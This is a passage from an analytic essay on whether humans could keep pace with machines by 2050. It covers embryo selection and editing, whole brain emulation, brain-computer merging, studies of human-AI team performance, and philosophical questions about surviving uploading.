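Editing embryos requires more genetic knowledge than selecting among them. A variant can help predict a trait just because people tend to inherit it along with the DNA that affects the trait, in which case changing the variant would do nothing. Editing would also require many changes. Suppose each correct edit adds 0.2 of an IQ point, so that a gain of 15 points takes 75 edits. If each edit has a 1% chance of damaging the embryo's DNA, the embryo has a 47% chance (0.99⁷⁵) of coming through undamaged.

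Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company would benefit if that were true, but researchers without a commercial interest would mostly agree with him.

More than 70 countries prohibit doctors from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress does not let the Food and Drug Administration consider applications to do so. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. These laws can change, but taboos can last a long time. Branwen notes that everyone expected human cloning to happen long ago, and as far as anyone knows it never has.

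### A child born in 2028 will be 22 in 2050

Genetic enhancement of embryos is too slow to lead a singularity by 2050. A child born in 2028 will be 22 in 2050, about the age when people finish a first degree, and most scientists do their important work later. So nearly all the genetically enhanced researchers of 2050 would have to come from embryos that parents choose in the next few years, using current methods.

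If scientists learned to make safe human eggs from stem cells by 2035, five laboratory generations would take until about 2038. The first children would be born in 2039 and would be only eleven in 2050.

A commenter on *SRG 4* adapted Good's argument to people, with an "ultraintelligent person" who could produce even better people. Each round of improvement takes at least twenty years, because the improved people have to grow up before they can improve anyone else. The first round will not finish by 2050 unless it has already started.

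### Should parents do it?

Critics object that ranking embryos implies that some lives, especially those of disabled people, are worth less than others. Defenders reply that parents can want an advantage for their own child without thinking less of other children, as they do when they pay for music lessons. They also distinguish ranking embryos from twentieth-century eugenics, in which governments sterilised people by force. That difference is important, although parents may feel they have little choice once their neighbours' children all have high scores.

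Another objection is inequality. A woman interviewed in CBS News's *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* paid Nucleus about $10,000, and City News Service puts a full cycle of treatment and selection at $50,000 to $200,000. Governments could subsidise selection for everyone, but they would also have to pay for IVF, which many couples would rather avoid.

The children cannot consent either. The usual reply is that selection does not wrong the child, since otherwise a different child would exist. That reply does not work for editing, because a mistake harms a particular child who might have been healthy.

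### Scanning, mapping and simulating a brain

Emulation skips childhood, because it copies an adult mind that already knows how to work. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap with three stages. With the methods that researchers have used on flies, they work like this:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve the brain, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
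2. Mapping. Software follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as places where it has joined two neurons together. This produces a connectome, a diagram of all the neurons and the connections (synapses) between them.
3. Simulating. Programmers add rules for how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, then connect the model to a simulated body or a robot.

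| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Essentially complete in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Complete in 2024 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex in 2025 |
| Human | about 86 billion | Small samples only |

The fly map has about 50 million synapses, and hundreds of researchers and volunteers helped correct it. The mouse sample, from the MICrONS project, has about half a billion synapses in a piece of visual cortex the size of a grain of sand. Before slicing it, the researchers recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the wiring with that activity.

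In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, describes how the virtual fly walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell, extends its proboscis and eats. Eon called this an upload, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the virtual fly cannot form memories because nothing in the model changes with experience. In September, scientists released a map of a male fly's nervous system with 166,700 neurons.

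### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Whether scientists could map one before 2050 depends on the rate of progress assumed. The largest complete brain map doubled in size about every four years between the worm's in 1986 and the fly's in 2024. At that pace, scientists would map a human brain in about 2107. If they finished a whole mouse brain in 2032, however, the doubling time since the fly would be less than a year, and at that faster pace they would map a human brain in about 2041.

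A map of a mouse brain by the early 2030s is possible, though nobody is working on one at the necessary scale. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that the job would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now suggests it would take about five years and $100 million. Scientists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which lets them use faster light microscopes. They can also stain neurons in different colours to make them easier to follow. Google's AI program PATHFINDER has greatly reduced the work of correcting the tracing.

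At the same price per neuron, a human map would cost about $120 billion. American companies spend several times that on data centres each year. The volume of tissue is the harder problem. PATHFINDER can check about 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours, and a human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields.

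Computing power is less of an obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reported that in 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built it from databases of cell types and typical connections, not by copying a particular mouse. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as the simulation. Chips with 8,600 times Fugaku's speed would have cost about $2.5 billion at the end of 2025, on a generous count that treats each bit-operation as a full operation. If prices kept falling at the rate Epoch AI measured, the chips would cost a little over $100,000 in 2050. The real cost would be higher, since the simulation ran more slowly than a living brain and human neurons have more connections.

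### Why a wiring map is not yet a mind

A connectome records which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strongly each connection passes on a signal or how learning alters it. It also leaves out the effects of chemicals such as octopamine, which spreads through an insect's brain and changes its overall state.

Modellers have to fill these gaps with guesses. In a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which *Troitsky Variant* explains in detail, every neuron has the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure each one. The model uses the number of synapses between two neurons as a proxy for the strength of their connection. Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a real fly that finds something sweet. When they tested the model's predictions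 by activating neurons in living flies, some were right and some were wrong.

So wiring alone can predict more behaviour than expected, at least for reflexes. But forty years after scientists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* makes the common objection that understanding how a brain works takes much more than mapping it. Supporters of emulation can reply that they don't need to understand a brain to copy it, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read. They are right, but they would still need to know which physical details to copy. If memories depend on proteins that the microscope does not show, a simulation built from a perfect wiring map of a person would have that person's reflexes but not their memories.

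It would also be hard to know whether a human emulation had worked. Researchers can check a model of a fly against thousands of living flies, but a person's memories are unique, and the scan would have destroyed the original brain. Friends could ask the emulation questions, but that would not show whether it would have made the same scientific discovery as the original person.

### The Age of Em

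An emulation running at normal speed would be no more intelligent than the person it came from. It could still bring about a singularity, because anyone with enough computers could copy it and speed it up. If a company ran a thousand copies of one excellent chip designer at ten times human speed, it would get ten thousand years of design work every year. However, the copies would tend to miss the same things.

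Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* works out the consequences of brain emulation, assuming that emulations, or "ems", arrive before other human-level AI. In his scenario, companies scan a small number of exceptionally productive people and make billions of copies. Since employers can always make another copy, competition pushes an em's wages down to roughly the cost of running it. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it experiences a year in less than nine hours. The economy doubles every month or so, and something else replaces the age of ems after only a year or two of calendar time. Ordinary humans cannot compete with ems for work, and those who have investments live on them.

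This would easily pass the growth test. The economics is plausible if one accepts the starting point, since the same argument about building workers applies to robots. But the starting point now looks wrong. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because it seemed achievable by extending existing technology. Since then AI has advanced from recognising simple images to proving famous theorems, while the largest complete emulation project has produced an emulated fly that cannot remember anything. If human-level AI comes first, companies will have little reason to pay for an em that simulates 86 billion neurons when an AI can do the same work on fewer chips.

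### Enhanced human or machine?

By its origin, an emulation is an enhanced human. It would begin with a human being's memories, affections and sense of right and wrong, which is a big advantage over an AI whose goals nobody has been able to check. (Whether it would be the same person as the original is a separate question.)

For everyone else, a brain emulation would behave more like a machine. It could run in many places at once, work without sleeping, and experience decades in the time a government spent debating a response. People without scans would lose their jobs and bargaining power much as they would in the gradual path to machine dominance, even though the new workers would have human memories.

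Emulations might also become less human over time. Employers would choose which ones to copy, and would presumably prefer those who worked hard and complained least. Engineers could then edit the copies to remove boredom or the wish to retire. After enough selection and editing, we could infer little from their human origin about what they wanted. A world run by emulations would therefore be human-led at first, if they kept human values and rights, but it might not stay that way.

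### What AI could speed up

AI can help with almost every technical step of genetic enhancement, but it would not make children grow up faster. It might find better scores, work out how to grow human eggs, or design more accurate editing tools. Better scores alone would not help much, since even a perfect one adds only about 4 points to what choosing among ten embryos can already provide.

Emulation has no such limit, and AI has already cut the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain by removing most of the human labour. More capable systems could design faster microscopes and work out the missing properties of neurons from recordings of living brains. If AI took over most scientific research in the 2030s, a human emulation by 2050 would be a realistic possibility, but machines would already be doing most of the research by then. In the essay for Asimov Press, the writer describes taking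 up emulation in the hope of making advanced AI safer by giving it human ways of thinking, and becoming less sure of this because AI is developing so quickly.

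## Can enhanced humans keep up with machines?

Given the timetables for brain implants, embryo enhancement and brain emulation, machines will probably surpass humans before anyone can improve a healthy adult's thinking by much. Some people who expect superhuman AI soon still argue that humans should merge with it, because otherwise humans will have to share the world with something more capable than themselves.

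### The case for merging

The oldest argument is that improving a human should be easier than building a mind from nothing. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest design problems, so engineers could build on a working mind instead of having to find out what a mind is and then construct all of it. He also thought amplification was already happening in 1993, since someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

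This was a sensible prediction in 1993, but nearly the opposite has happened. Neural networks let researchers build AI without understanding the mind, while engineers trying to enhance the brain have found no similar shortcut.

In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Sam Altman wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will clash, so it would be better for humans and machines to form one team whose members all care about one another. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

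Altman defined merging loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones were directing what people did and social media was determining how they felt. He admitted that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. These examples weaken his case, because in them software was steering people.

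He has since sounded milder. TechRadar quoted his later remark that "the merge happens slowly", and The Nation (2026) contrasted the 2017 essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

Elon Musk has argued that people communicate too slowly and warned that even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans in the position of house cats. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that society will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep its grasp on the world.

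The best argument for merging with machines is that an enhanced human, like an emulation, would start out with human values, so nobody would have to instil them by training. Chalmers makes this point and adds that human values are imperfect, but that we at least understand their imperfections.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Machines | Enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one round of improvement | Months | About 15 years for an implant, more than 20 for a child |
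| Copying | Run the same file on more computers | One operation or one upbringing per person |
| Room for growth | More and better chips | Limited by the brain, unless a machine does the extra thinking |
| Consent and approval | Companies decide, unless governments intervene | Each patient must agree, and regulators must approve each device |
| Values | Developers try to train them in, and cannot reliably check them | Human at first |

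The difference in speed matters most, because gains compound. Suppose AI helps to cut the time for a new generation of implants to eight years, which allows three generations by 2050. If each generation makes people 20% better at designing the next, they end up about 1.7 times as good as they are now (1.2³). Suppose machines improve by 2% in each round, but a round takes six months. After 48 rounds, they are about 2.6 times as good, even though each gain was a tenth as large.

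Engineers can improve an implant's software more often than that, without another operation. But this improves the machine part of the combination and would do little for the brain.

Machines can be copied, which widens the gap between them and enhanced humans. A company that trains one model to design chips well can run thousands of copies the same day if it has enough computers, while enhancing a human chip designer improves only that person.

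A human brain uses about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Neurons may well do more thinking per watt than today's chips, but companies can keep adding chips. An implant could give someone access to that computing power with no obvious limit, but nearly all the growth would happen outside the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concluded that people who wanted to match machines in speed and capacity would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely in the long run.

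The need for medical approval slows the development of brain implants, though it is also the main reason patients can trust them. In most countries, an AI company needs no comparable permission to train a more capable model.

Enhanced humans clearly start ahead of machines only in their values, and Vinge doubted even that advantage. He had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was the safer route, but concluded that he could not. He wrote that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be much kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". There is some historical support for his doubt, because people with great power over others have often abused it. But machines could have a much wider range of goals than humans, including goals that leave no place for people. It is reasonable to prefer the more familiar risk of enhanced humans,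 provided that their values stay human.

### Do the gains run out?

Robin Hanson doubted in the 1990s that improving minds would lead to runaway growth, because people would use up the easiest improvements first. He pointed out that neither decades of rising average IQ scores nor engineers' use of better and better design software had led to such growth.

Yudkowsky, quoted in a message by Hanson, answered that these examples contain no feedback loop. Rising IQ scores did not improve whatever was raising them, and better chips did not improve their designers' brains. He argued that people who enhanced their own intelligence would notice improvements they could not have thought of before, so each round of enhancement would give them a new list of easy gains.

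Yudkowsky is right about the examples, but he assumes that each new list contains enough worthwhile improvements. The same uncertainty about returns to research affects AI. Timing is a more immediate problem for enhanced humans, because they would get a new list only about every fifteen years, even if every list were full of easy gains.

### Working with AI without an implant

A milder form of augmentation is learning to work well with AI. If a person and an AI together always did better than the AI alone, people would remain useful without surgery, however capable machines became.

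Chess was the first good test of this idea. Vinge had suggested in 1993 that tournaments should admit teams of humans and computers, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were especially good at judging which program to trust in each position.

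The human contribution did not last, because chess programs became so strong that a person who overrules a program is now far more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players can use programs and take days over a move, the best players now draw nearly all their games.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers put the 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations.

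| Comparison | Effect of combining (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI alone was better than they were, adding people usually made the results worse. In one experiment, the AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In the same set-up with photographs of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, although their average gain on creative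 tasks (0.19) could have been due to chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that these experiments came before the leading language models and mostly tested simple classifiers. But if the pattern still holds, adding a person makes the results worse on every task at which AI overtakes people.

Newer studies mostly fit the pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI got 68.9% of the questions right, and the participants' majority answer got 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was raised the score to only 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI got alone.

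A larger gain was possible, because the people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew whether to pick the people's answer or the AI's would have scored about 78%. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help. On the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, the researchers showed people its two likeliest answers with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The improvement came mostly from people accepting the AI's correct suggestions, and they hardly got better at catching its mistakes.

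In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human forecaster with the best AI model did not improve predictions of how new ventures would do. That test only merged predictions that people and AI had made separately, so working together might have helped. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models' errors overlap too much with people's for combined predictions to reliably do better on real forecasting questions, and that changing the models' instructions helped little.

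As an AI becomes more accurate, people find it harder to improve on its results because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The framework in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) implies that if people keep every answer on which they and the AI agree, they must correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI gets 950 out of 1,000 cases right, and a doctor corrects 30 of its 50 mistakes. She improves the result if she wrongly overrules it in fewer than 30 of the other 950 cases, an error rate of about 3%. If the AI gets 995 right and she corrects three of its five mistakes, she can wrongly overrule it in at most two of the other 995 cases and still improve the result.

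In seven medical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less when it is much better than they are. Joint work could still succeed if people and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

A person may also help by being in the right place. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, had AI models share control of a small maze game with a human. Each turn, the model could either move its own figure or ask the human to move theirs. On the first move, the three models that could solve the maze alone asked the human about 80% of the time if the human was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. When they asked, they always recommended a direction. Four of the researchers played the human role, so the experiment is only an illustration. But many jobs could come to look like this, with AI deciding and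 people moving things until robots can do it.

None of these studies paired the strongest models of late 2026 with experts working in their own field. The best evidence on such pairings comes from the AI companies, where researchers still choose most of the directions and judge the results. So people add value to the best systems, at least where nobody can quickly check an answer.

People also know what they want. Someone who asks an AI to plan a holiday is the best judge of whether the plan is good, even if the AI has far more information about hotels. Better AI does not make this knowledge less useful, but it keeps people in charge only if the AI or its owner acts on what they want.

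### Who would be doing the thinking?

Suppose a doctor with an excellent implant has to choose a treatment. The implant reads all the research, compares fifty options and presents two, and she picks one. This feels to her like an ordinary decision, but the implant has done almost all the work. If people who merged with machines made every important decision this way, the machines could still be dominant.

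One reply is that human minds already work like this. In comments from 1998, Vinge imagined a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than an ordinary person's, but whose "intuition" was extraordinarily good because vast machinery supported it. We are unaware of most of what our own brains do and rely on those hidden processes even for creativity, but we don't usually think that a part such as the visual cortex controls us.

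The comparison holds only in part, because our unconscious processes developed with the rest of us, whereas a company would design the machine part and could change it with an update. The human part would be in charge only if it could notice and reject bad advice, and the people in Xu and colleagues' experiment were poor at that even when the suggestions appeared on a screen. An implant might make it harder, because a suggestion that felt like your own idea would be difficult to distrust.

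### Would the merged person still be you?

A person who merged completely with machines might not survive the process. Chalmers considers a gradual version in which tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and then replace them, until no biological neurons are left. This raises the questions of whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do either. If silicon devices replaced a person's neurons one by one, consciousness would have to vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end it. If it faded, the person might lose the experience of colour, then of sound, while behaving normally and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He finds this implausible too, so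 he concludes that consciousness would probably remain.

His argument is weakest on whether conscious experience would fade. The devices would imitate the neurons perfectly, so the person would say that everything felt normal whether it did or not.

Chalmers gives one argument against the idea that a person survives uploading and one for it. Suppose a company scans Dave's brain harmlessly and runs the scan on a computer. The program seems not to be Dave, because Dave is still there, and it is hard to see how destroying his brain during the scan would have turned the program into him. Now suppose doctors instead replace 1% of his brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all.

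Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual replacement but unsure whether they would survive being scanned and destroyed. Other philosophers are divided on a similar case, a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards thinking that the person would survive and 31% towards thinking that they would die.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. People who expect to survive merging often assume that a person is a pattern of information. She objects that a pattern can exist in two places at once, whereas a person cannot. She also thinks people should be very cautious about gradual replacement, because it might end someone's life at a point nobody could identify. Chalmers would reply that ordinary life replaces the matter in our brains over the years, and we don't think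 this is slowly killing us.

This reply works for devices that do exactly what the old neurons did, but such devices would not help anyone keep up with machines. To keep up, people would have to change how their minds work. Chalmers thinks they could survive this too if each stage followed naturally from the one before, much as a child becomes an adult. Vinge wondered how much sympathy a mind that had grown great enough would feel for the person it once was. If it felt very little, someone could survive merging with machines but lose the human values that were the best reason to merge.

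Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species. In a sense it would, if everybody merged with machines. But if everyone chose to merge and survived, the species would end without anyone dying, which would be very different from the extinction people usually fear.

### Who would get to merge?

One person who read a draft of Vinge's 1993 paper warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Warwick's remark about a human "subspecies" suggests that this elite might not treat other people kindly.

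The usual reply is that new technology starts expensive and becomes cheap, as mobile phones did. In his 1998 comments, Vinge expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that they would displace old ones almost everywhere. But he also thought there might be a kind of "third world" scattered through every country, perhaps from one city block to the next, with severe social strain.

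Brain surgery is unlikely to become as cheap as a phone unless robots do nearly all of it. Getting the surgery late would also matter more than getting a phone late, because people who became much more intelligent ten years before everyone else could use that time to write the rules in their own favour.

Machines can create an elite too, since a few companies own the best AI. Inequality is therefore a reason against merging with machines mainly if people would share the benefits of AI more equally without merging. They might, because giving someone an account with an AI service is much easier than giving them an operation.

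### Where humans might end up

Chalmers listed four possibilities for humans in a world with superintelligence:

- **Extinction.** No humans are left.
- **Isolation.** Humans survive but have little or no contact with the superintelligent systems, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- **Inferiority.** Humans share a world with these systems but are not their equals.
- **Integration.** Humans become superintelligent themselves, through enhancement or uploading.

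He preferred integration. He thought isolation would be like a culture shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority, he thought, might not work because the machines would be so much faster, and it risked making human lives less significant, though it would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else.

He may overstate how bad it is to be inferior. Nearly everyone already lives among people who are cleverer or more powerful, and most still find their own lives worthwhile. Whether the stronger side respects the rights of the weaker probably matters more than the size of the gap. Without that respect, humans would not be safe in isolation either, since the machines could take their land or electricity at any time.

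For enhanced humans to come before superhuman AI, people would have to stop AI development for decades but let research on brains and genes continue. It is much more likely that machines will come first and that their discoveries will make enhancement possible. The two routes also help each other, as Vinge expected when he wrote that AI research would often be useful for amplifying human intelligence, and vice versa.

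This order undermines merging as a defence against machines. Warwick and Musk want people to merge with machines so that machines cannot leave them behind or rule them. But if merging depends on science that only superhuman AI can do, people will have to live alongside that AI for years without enhancement. If they keep it under control during those years, they will have solved the problem another way, and could then decide whether to merge for other reasons, such as a better memory or a longer life.
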